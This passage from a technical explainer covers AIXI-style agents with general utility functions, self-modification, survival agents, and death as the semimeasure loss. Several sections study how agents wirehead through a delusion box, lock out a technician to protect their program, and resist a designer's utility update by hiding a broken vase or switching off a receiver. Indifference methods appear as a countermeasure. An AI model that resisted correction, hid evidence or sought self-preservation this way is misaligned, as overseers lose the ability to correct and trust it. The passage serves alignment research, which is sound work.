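and no plan can be worth more, since no function returns more than 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ the value is 10, compared with 8 for a robot that keeps its function and earns 0.8 at every step. The ordinary part of each action can be anything, so the chess agent may play as badly as it likes.

An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful change, and it may damage its own circuits by accident.

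The theorem about realistic agents is reassuring because it shows that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also take optimal actions according to the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would act worse than its current one after some percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so the switch would lower the expected value of its plan, and an optimal policy would not choose it. The same argument applies to every later switch.

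Unlike Hibbard's result, this one holds for every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. The agent may still make harmless changes. For example, it may rewrite its code to run faster, or delete its instructions for what to do after setting fire to the house if it will never set fire to the house.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action would modify it, whereas a real robot would have to learn this. It also assumes that nobody else changes the agent's utility function, and that the agent's beliefs and utility functions don't depend on the modifications. Everitt and his coauthors add that the chess agent could still tamper with the program that displays the board, just as Bob's robot could play a film to its camera.

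In this scheme, Heinisch's Agent 1 is ignorant. Agent 2 is nearly hedonistic, but it judges the step at which it changes its utility function by the old function, so a penalty can sometimes deter it. A fully hedonistic agent already uses the new function at that step. Agent 3 has no exact counterpart, but it fails for the same reason as a hedonistic agent, since it can choose the function used to evaluate it.

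Agent 4 is realistic. Everitt and his coauthors also count Hibbard's value function as realistic, so a paper that Heinisch's post cites already contained the fourth kind of agent. They argue that designers who neglect self-modification are likely to build one of the two faulty kinds. An agent whose program simply maximizes the utility it gets at each step, as in reinforcement learning, is hedonistic. An agent whose world model leaves out the agent itself, as AIXI's does, is typically ignorant.

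### Survival agents

A hedonistic agent that has set its utility function to 1 has only the new function left to protect. In the worst case that Everitt and his coauthors describe, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its maximal scores, and may be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone switches it off. They did not work out which conditions lead to each case.

Ring and Orseau obtained a survival agent from a reward maximizer that had no incentive to change itself. They gave the agent a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its observations, and put its program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite the program. An outside device runs whatever program is stored there. They call such an agent mortal because a change to its program can leave it unable to maximize its utility.

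For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step while its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise. They argue that the reward maximizer acts like this agent, but only for a special case with two possible programs, the original and a simpleton. This simpleton is worse off than the one in the gambit, because it makes the delusion box output a reward of 0 forever.

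As long as the reward maximizer has its original program, it sets the box to output a reward of 1. If the environment replaces the program with the simpleton, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also look the same number of steps ahead, so the same behavior is best for both.

Suppose such an agent has 1,000 steps left and there is a 1 percent chance that a technician is about to overwrite its program. That chance lowers the agent's expected reward by about 10 units. Cleaning the floor gains it nothing, because it already gets the maximum reward at every step. It will therefore lock the technician out if it can, and it won't clean the floor.

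The argument is exact for an agent that knows its true environment, but Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way. They also assume that the agent still receives all its other information while it fakes the reward, without which it couldn't see the technician coming.

The goal of survival can also make an agent stop learning. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent is sufficiently confident of this pattern, it never takes that action again, so it will never find out if the action has become harmless or even useful.

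The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it has to replace its view of the world to fake success. It may first look for a safe state where it can use the box undisturbed. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways to reach one. The prediction-seeking agent also can't see the world while it uses the box, and it makes some errors every time it looks at a complicated world.

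The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because a simpleton learns nothing. But keeping its program intact doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything, so it still has to investigate the world. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that it doesn't turn into a survival agent.

### Resisting Bob's corrections

A realistic agent avoids changing its own utility function, and it has the same reason to keep Bob from changing it. In the earlier robot example, the robot broke a vase because its utility function didn't mention vases. That function assigns 0.9 to each job cleaned fast and 0.8 to each job cleaned carefully. Bob now plans an update that will make the robot clean carefully, and the robot has 100 jobs ahead of it.

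The robot judges the update by its present utility function. It expects a utility of 90 without the update and 80 with it, so it is willing to give up as much as 10 to stop Bob, perhaps by sweeping up the broken pieces before he sees them or by switching off its wireless receiver. Bob's update has the same defect as a command that returns 1 for every history, since each creates a later robot that does worse by the present function.

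Everitt and his coauthors acknowledge that if the first utility function was specified incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist the designers' attempts to change it. They also see problems for two features that designers might want to keep. An agent that learns its values through changes to its utility function will want to stop learning. An agent with a rule that makes it explore at random may delete the rule, because random exploration usually lowers expected utility.

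Dewey's value learner avoids the first of these problems. Its candidate utility functions and its rule for learning which one is right together form a single fixed function, so the agent protects its learning too. If the rule counts Bob's update as evidence about what he wants, the robot can accept the update. However, the robot will also protect the rule. If its designers later find that the rule rewards leading questions, the robot will resist correction as strongly as one whose designers forgot the vase.

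An ignorant agent has no such objection, because its calculations leave out the effect of an update on its later actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a forum summary of a 2021 paper by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, describes a related case in which a person may override what the agent does. Some standard agents ignore this possibility, which leaves them open to correction. An ignorant robot, though, would be just as willing to damage its own processor, because it would also ignore the effect of that damage on its later actions.

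Designers could also change the agent's incentives. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) covers methods that modify an agent's reward system so that the agent won't, for example, manipulate the probability that someone powers it off or changes its reward function. For Bob's robot, the designers might add 10 to the total score if Bob installs the update. The robot then expects 90 whether or not he installs it, so it has no reason to stop him.

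The amount has to match what the robot expects to lose. If the designers add 9, the robot still gains by resisting, and if they add 11, it gains by breaking another vase to make Bob install the update sooner. Even with exactly 10, the robot has no reason to help Bob. If its wireless receiver fails before he can install the update, the robot gains nothing by repairing the receiver.

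## When is the generalized agent mathematically well defined?

An agent can maximize expected utility only if each plan's expected utility is finite, some plan attains the maximum, and every history that could occur has a utility. AIXI's reward sum meets these conditions because the rewards are bounded, a finite horizon or a discount keeps their total finite, and a program that stops producing percepts yields no further reward. An arbitrary utility function $U$ can violate any of these conditions.

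### Utilities without an upper limit

Suppose Bob's robot runs forever, and $U$ counts the pictures of a clean floor that the robot receives before the first picture of a dirty one. (If no dirty picture ever arrives, let $U$ be 0.) This count has no upper limit, and it can grow much faster than the weights of the environment programs shrink. A program that outputs exactly $10^{100}$ clean pictures can be short, because it only has to contain a description of that number. If the description adds 30 bits, the program's weight falls by a factor of about a billion, but it still contributes about $10^{91}$ to the expected utility. A slightly longer program outputs $10^{10^{100}}$ clean pictures and contributes far more.

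That the sum has no finite value follows from a theorem by de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*. It applies to any agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability, provided that some program can compute lower bounds for these probabilities. $U$ itself doesn't have to be computable. It is enough that a program can read the beginning of a history and sometimes guarantee a minimum utility, and that these guarantees have no upper limit. The proof has four steps:

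1. For any number $N$, a program can find a beginning that guarantees a utility of at least $N$. It runs the calculations for all beginnings in parallel, so one that never finishes can't block it.
2. A short program can therefore be an environment with enormous utility. It computes some number $N$, finds a matching beginning and outputs it as percepts.
3. List all programs, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ outputs. For every computable function $f$, $B(n)$ exceeds $f(n)$ infinitely often, because some program can look up its own position in the list and output a number larger than $f$ gives there.
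4. The environment that uses the number $B(n)$ has a probability of at least $1/f(n)$ for some computable $f$. Infinitely often, its utility is greater than $f(n)$, so utility times probability is at least 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of 1 or more can't converge. The expected utility is therefore infinite, or undefined if large negative terms offset the positive ones.

These environments output the same percepts whatever the agent does, so cleaning the floor and standing still both have an infinite or undefined value, and the agent can't rank them. Experience doesn't help as long as the remaining futures have no highest utility, because infinitely many such environments still fit the history.

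Heinisch's agent avoids the divergence because a finite set of percepts and a last step $m$ leave it only finitely many histories to consider. Neither restriction is enough on its own. Counting clean pictures requires only two percepts but still diverges because the robot may run forever. A robot that acts only once can have the same problem if there are infinitely many percepts and their utilities rise fast enough. Heinisch considers the finite horizon a very problematic assumption.

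Even when the expected utility is finite, the agent can make strange choices. If a plan gives a probability of $10^{-20}$ to a history with a utility of $10^{30}$, that history adds $10^{10}$ to the plan's value. The robot will then choose that plan over one that leads to a clean floor with a utility of 0.8.

For infinite percept sets, Heinisch proposes utilities that can be infinite. She would take them from the Levi-Civita field, which extends the real numbers with an infinitesimal $\delta$, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Its reciprocal $1/\delta$ is infinite, so a utility can be, for example, $-3/\delta+5$. The finite parts of two utilities affect which is higher only if their infinite parts are equal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested the hyperreal numbers, but Heinisch didn't see how to implement them. A computer can store approximate Levi-Civita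 numbers using floating-point arithmetic.

She had met someone who argued that his ideal utility function assigned infinite negative utility to every moment at which he was not alive. If death has infinite negative utility $-1/\delta$, a luxurious life with a 1.1 percent risk of death is worth about $-0.011/\delta+1{,}000{,}000$, and a dull life with a 1 percent risk is worth about $-0.010/\delta+10$. He chooses the dull life, and no finite amount of luxury would change his mind. An agent with AIXI's prior and this kind of utility function would rarely find two plans with exactly the same risk of death, so the finite part of the function would hardly ever affect its choices.

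The new numbers alone aren't enough to handle de Blanc's case. The partial sums of $1+1+1+\cdots$ have no limit in the Levi-Civita field, because any infinite number is infinitely far from all of them. Heinisch would need an additional rule for such sums, and she doesn't give one in her post.

### Always one more step

Heinisch notes that the set of actions has to stay finite in any case, or the agent may have no best action. An unlimited lifetime can cause the same problem even with only two actions. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, the agent can wait or act at each step, and acting for the first time at step $t$ yields $1-1/t$. As in Hutter's holiday example, waiting one more step always yields more, but waiting forever yields 0, so no plan is best.

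Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. In plain words, the first $n$ steps of any infinite history must determine its utility more and more precisely as $n$ grows, whatever happens afterwards. If $\omega$ is an infinite history and $\omega_{1:n}$ its first $n$ steps, the condition is

$$u(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega'),$$

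where $\omega'$ runs over all histories that start with the same $n$ steps. The infimum is the lowest utility still possible, and the supremum is the highest (or the limits that the utilities approach).

The payoff $1-1/t$ fails this test because waiting forever has utility 0, but an agent that has waited a million steps can still get almost 1. Discounted rewards pass the test. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, all the rewards after step 10 together change the total by less than 0.001.

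The proof that continuity guarantees a best plan starts with a series of plans whose expected utilities approach the highest possible value. There are only finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these plans begin with the same action, and the proof keeps only those. There are also finitely many percepts, so infinitely many of the remaining plans choose the same next action as each other after every possible percept. Repeating this selection at every step produces a single plan that agrees with plans in the series for more and more steps.

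If the utility function is continuous, plans that agree for long enough have nearly the same expected utility, so some plan attains the highest value. The utility function in the waiting example is not continuous. As $t$ grows, the plan "act at step $t$" agrees with the plan "never act" for longer, but its utility approaches 1, while never acting has utility 0.

Wyeth and Hutter only outline this argument, but Mennen wrote out a proof in 2012 for utility functions that take an environment program and the agent's actions as input. The utility may settle later in some programs than in others, but the combined weight of the programs in which it hasn't settled by step $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Because Mennen's utilities are bounded, these programs can't change the result much when $n$ is large.

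Mennen also suggests a method for when continuity fails. At the first step, the agent picks a plan whose utility is within a small margin, say 0.01, of the upper limit, and follows it forever. Acting at step 200 qualifies, since it gives a utility of 0.995. The agent must not choose again later, because at step 200 a plan to act at step 300 would also qualify, and the agent could keep postponing the action.

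With finite sets of actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is bounded, so de Blanc's divergence can't occur. If utility had no upper limit, one could always choose a next action and percept after which it still had no upper limit. Repeating this choice would produce an infinite history in which utility remained unbounded after every finite beginning, but continuity requires that a long enough beginning approximately determine the utility.

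A best plan can exist even when $u$ is not continuous, and requiring continuity excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose $u$ is 1 if the robot never breaks a vase and 0 otherwise. The robot can still break one after any number of careful steps, so $u$ is not continuous, although standing still forever might be a perfectly good plan. The designers could make $u$ continuous by shrinking the penalty for later breakages towards zero, but then the robot would have less and less reason to avoid them.

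### Stopping as death

AIXI has to include programs that stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can tell in general which ones they are. Suppose the agent's beliefs $\nu$ give a clean picture probability 0.6 and a dirty one 0.3 after the history $h$ and the action $a$. The semimeasure loss is the missing 0.1, or in general

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha).$$

A utility function over complete histories is undefined for a history that breaks off early. Heinisch's formula implicitly gives such a history a utility of 0, because its inner sum includes only programs that produce all $m$ percepts. Similarly, in AIXI's own formula, a program that outputs nine rewards of 1 and stops before the tenth and last step adds nothing. The recursive value function used in later work on AIXI counts those nine rewards, because it weights each reward by the probability that it arrives. Martin, Everitt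 and Hutter (2016) note in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the two formulas are not equivalent.

Martin and colleagues use the recursive version and interpret the semimeasure loss as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. One can instead assign the missing probability to an extra percept that has reward 0 and repeats forever. They prove that every policy has the same value in the original and modified environments, so an agent that maximizes expected reward treats death like an endless state with reward 0.

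This hidden 0 can reverse the agent's behaviour. Suppose the robot has ten steps left, earns 0.8 per step by cleaning, and can drive down the stairs, which certainly ends its percepts. Cleaning is worth 8 and the stairs are worth 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, cleaning is worth $10\cdot(-0.2)=-2$ and the stairs are still worth 0, so the robot drives down the stairs. When probabilities add up to one, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change the agent's behaviour. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are nonnegative and some action has a positive value, and seeks death if all rewards are negative.

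They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire, because an agent that received only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself enough to endanger people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a considerable design problem.

An agent that doesn't know its environment also becomes overconfident about its survival. Suppose two programs predict the same percepts, except that one stops with probability 1/2 at every step. If they start with equal weights, after ten more percepts the risky program has 1/1024 of the other's weight. This happens even if the risky program is the true one, since only the agent's death would be evidence for it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death from the actions it takes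 goes to zero with probability 1, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that actions it never tries, such as jumping off a cliff, are deadly.

### Stopping as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing percepts may just be a bad predictor. In that case, the missing 0.1 is the share of the agent's belief that makes no prediction, and it doesn't measure the robot's chance of dying.

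They treat this share as ignorance. The agent doesn't know which picture will arrive when the prediction is missing, so it considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. These distributions form the core of $\nu$. In the example, the probability of a clean picture can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7.

The agent evaluates a plan by the worst distribution in the core. Suppose a clean picture has utility 1 and a dirty one 0.5. The worst distribution assigns all of the missing 0.1 to the dirty picture, so the value is $0.6\cdot1+0.4\cdot0.5=0.8$. If the missing 0.1 were instead treated as the probability of death, with utility 0, the value would be $0.6\cdot1+0.3\cdot0.5+0.1\cdot0=0.75$. A third method, Solomonoff normalization, ignores the programs that make no prediction and rescales the rest, which gives $0.75/0.9\approx0.83$.

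The worst-case value has a general formula, the Choquet integral. For a nonnegative utility function,

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty\nu(u\ge b)\,db.$$

For each level $b$, the formula takes the probability that the utility is at least $b$, and it adds up these probabilities over all levels. In the example, the utility is at least 0.5 whichever picture arrives, so the levels up to 0.5 contribute $0.5\cdot1$. Only the clean picture reaches the levels between 0.5 and 1, and they contribute $0.5\cdot0.6=0.3$. The total is again 0.8. For bounded utilities, this agreement holds in general:

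$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\in\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp.$$

The forum post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* therefore describes the Choquet integral as a pessimistic expectation.

### One definition for both readings

Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI has a continuous utility function $u$ that gives a nonnegative number to every infinite history and to every finite one at which the percepts might stop. When the agent follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, there is a probability distribution $P_{\nu^\pi}$ over all these histories. The probability of stopping exactly after a given finite history is the semimeasure loss at that point. The value of a policy is its ordinary expected utility, and the agent follows the policy with the highest value under the universal prior $\xi$:

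$$V^\pi_{\nu,u}=\int u\,dP_{\nu^\pi},\qquad \pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}=\arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{\xi,u}.$$

The designers now have to assign a utility to each history that ends. If they believe that stopping is death, they can choose that utility to reflect how bad death is. But continuity requires the utility of stopping to approach the utility of going on as the stopping time gets later, so they can't impose the same penalty for death whenever it happens.

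Anyone who prefers the pessimistic reading can give each finite history the utility of its worst infinite continuation. Wyeth and Hutter show that the ordinary expectation then equals the Choquet integral. The converse fails because a utility function may assign death a lower utility than any possible continuation, which no Choquet integral over infinite histories can express.

AIXI's usual value function is a special case of the Choquet integral if rewards are nonnegative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation of a history that breaks off then gives 0 reward at every remaining step, so the history's value comes only from the rewards already collected. Treating the end of the history as the agent's death gives the same value.

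### The perilous environment

If 0 is not a possible reward, the two readings can lead to different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

Always choosing the safe action is worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1$ under both readings. If stopping is death, always choosing the risky action is worth

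$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=2\cdot\frac{1/4}{1-1/4}=\frac23,$$

because the reward at step $t$ arrives with probability $2^{-t}$. The agent plays it safe.

For the pessimistic reading, Wyeth and Hutter note only that the risky policy is worth more than 2/3. Its exact value depends on the lowest possible reward, which is 1 if the environment's two rewards are the only ones. Suppose the percepts stop after exactly $t$ rewards of 2. The agent has collected $2-2\cdot2^{-t}$, and the worst continuation pays 1 at every later step, which adds $2^{-t}$. The history is therefore worth $2-2^{-t}$. Its probability is $2^{-t}\cdot\tfrac12=2^{-t-1}$, since the agent has to survive $t$ steps and fail at the next. Adding up over all $t$ gives

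$$\sum_{t=0}^\infty2^{-t-1}\left(2-2^{-t}\right)=2-\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-1/4}=2-\frac23=\frac43.$$

This is more than 1, so the agent takes the risky action. Solomonoff normalization would make the risky policy look even better, because it leaves out the possibility of stopping. The agent would then expect a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 2.

Now subtract 1 from both rewards, and take the safe reward as the lowest possible one again.

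| Rewards (safe, risky) | Policy values if stopping is death | Policy values under the pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Safe 1, risky 2/3 | Safe 1, risky 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Safe 0, risky 1/3 | Safe 0, risky 1/3 |

Under the death reading, the recommended action changes from safe to risky, for the same reason that the robot drove down the stairs. The pessimistic values all fall by 1, so their order stays the same, which is an advantage of the Choquet integral. The integral would also keep a robot with negative rewards off the stairs, because stopping would count as receiving the worst possible reward forever.

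However, the pessimistic choice depends on rewards that the environment never gives. If the lowest possible reward is $c$, the risky policy is worth $\tfrac23(1+c)$, which is more than 1 only if $c > 1/2$. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards therefore makes the agent choose the safe policy, even though the environment is unchanged.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that one might look for a better-founded normalization instead. Wyeth's summary, *AIXI with general utility functions*, calls the work an early conference paper without complete proofs. For now, designers would have to choose an interpretation, and that choice can affect how willing a capable agent is to risk its existence, as the perilous environment shows.

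### Computing the value from below

The pessimistic reading also has a computability advantage. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can produce better and better lower bounds that approach its true value, even if nobody ever knows how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if $u$ is continuous and both $u$ and the environment are lower semicomputable, then the highest pessimistic value that any policy can reach is also lower semicomputable.

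The agent's estimate of value can only rise with longer calculation, because longer calculation only adds predictions. A program that has produced no percept may still produce one, and until it does, the agent assumes the worst. Whatever the program finally predicts can't be worse than that. If stopping counts as death with a value of 0 and rewards can be negative, a late prediction may lower the estimate, and the theorem no longer applies.

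This may help to prove that the bounded variant AIXI*tl* approaches AIXI. It doesn't make the agent computable or directly improve the known approximations to AIXI, which need only a weaker property.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality?

A well-defined best policy is best only by the agent's own expectations. Heinisch gave no proof that AIXI remains Pareto optimal when a utility function replaces its reward signal, but the proof is short for a fixed last step and finite utilities. If another agent did at least as well in every environment and better in one, it would have a higher weighted average utility, because every environment has a positive weight. But the utility maximizer already has the highest weighted average.

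We learn almost nothing about AIXI from knowing that it is Pareto optimal. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy, even one that always stands still, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. To show that no other policy dominates a given one, they take a history after which the two policies choose different actions. They then construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment. Leike extended the result to policies that choose actions at random in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

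The proof relies on environments that can reward any action, and a general utility function may not allow this. If $U$ is 1 when the robot's first action is to ask Bob and 0 otherwise, a robot that doesn't ask does worse than one that does in every environment that keeps producing percepts. So Pareto optimality isn't trivial for every utility function, but it is still a weak guarantee.

AIXI also has the highest score on the intelligence measure in *From AGI to ASI*, but that measure uses the universal prior, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another.

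Their example is a "dogmatic" prior. Suppose the robot's policy is to stand still, which yields 10 percent of the maximum reward. The prior gives about 95 percent of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the robot stands still but gives 0 reward forever once it moves, and the other 5 percent to the ordinary universal prior. Moving is therefore worth at most 5 percent of the maximum reward, less than standing still, so the robot stands still. While it does, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so their weights never change and the robot never learns that moving is harmless. On the machine that produces this prior, every program for the old machine needs only about 5 extra bits.

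A utility function over pictures doesn't stop a prior from trapping the robot, because the threatened penalty can be permanently dirty floors instead of zero reward. Designers who replace the reward therefore still have to choose a prior that avoids this trap. Leike and Hutter call their dogmatic machine unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

More exploration can overcome a bad prior. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds periods of exploration to AIXI. In every computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero, whichever universal machine it uses. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, since an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap where no action makes much difference. To meet it, BayesExp also has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely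 damaging or dangerous.
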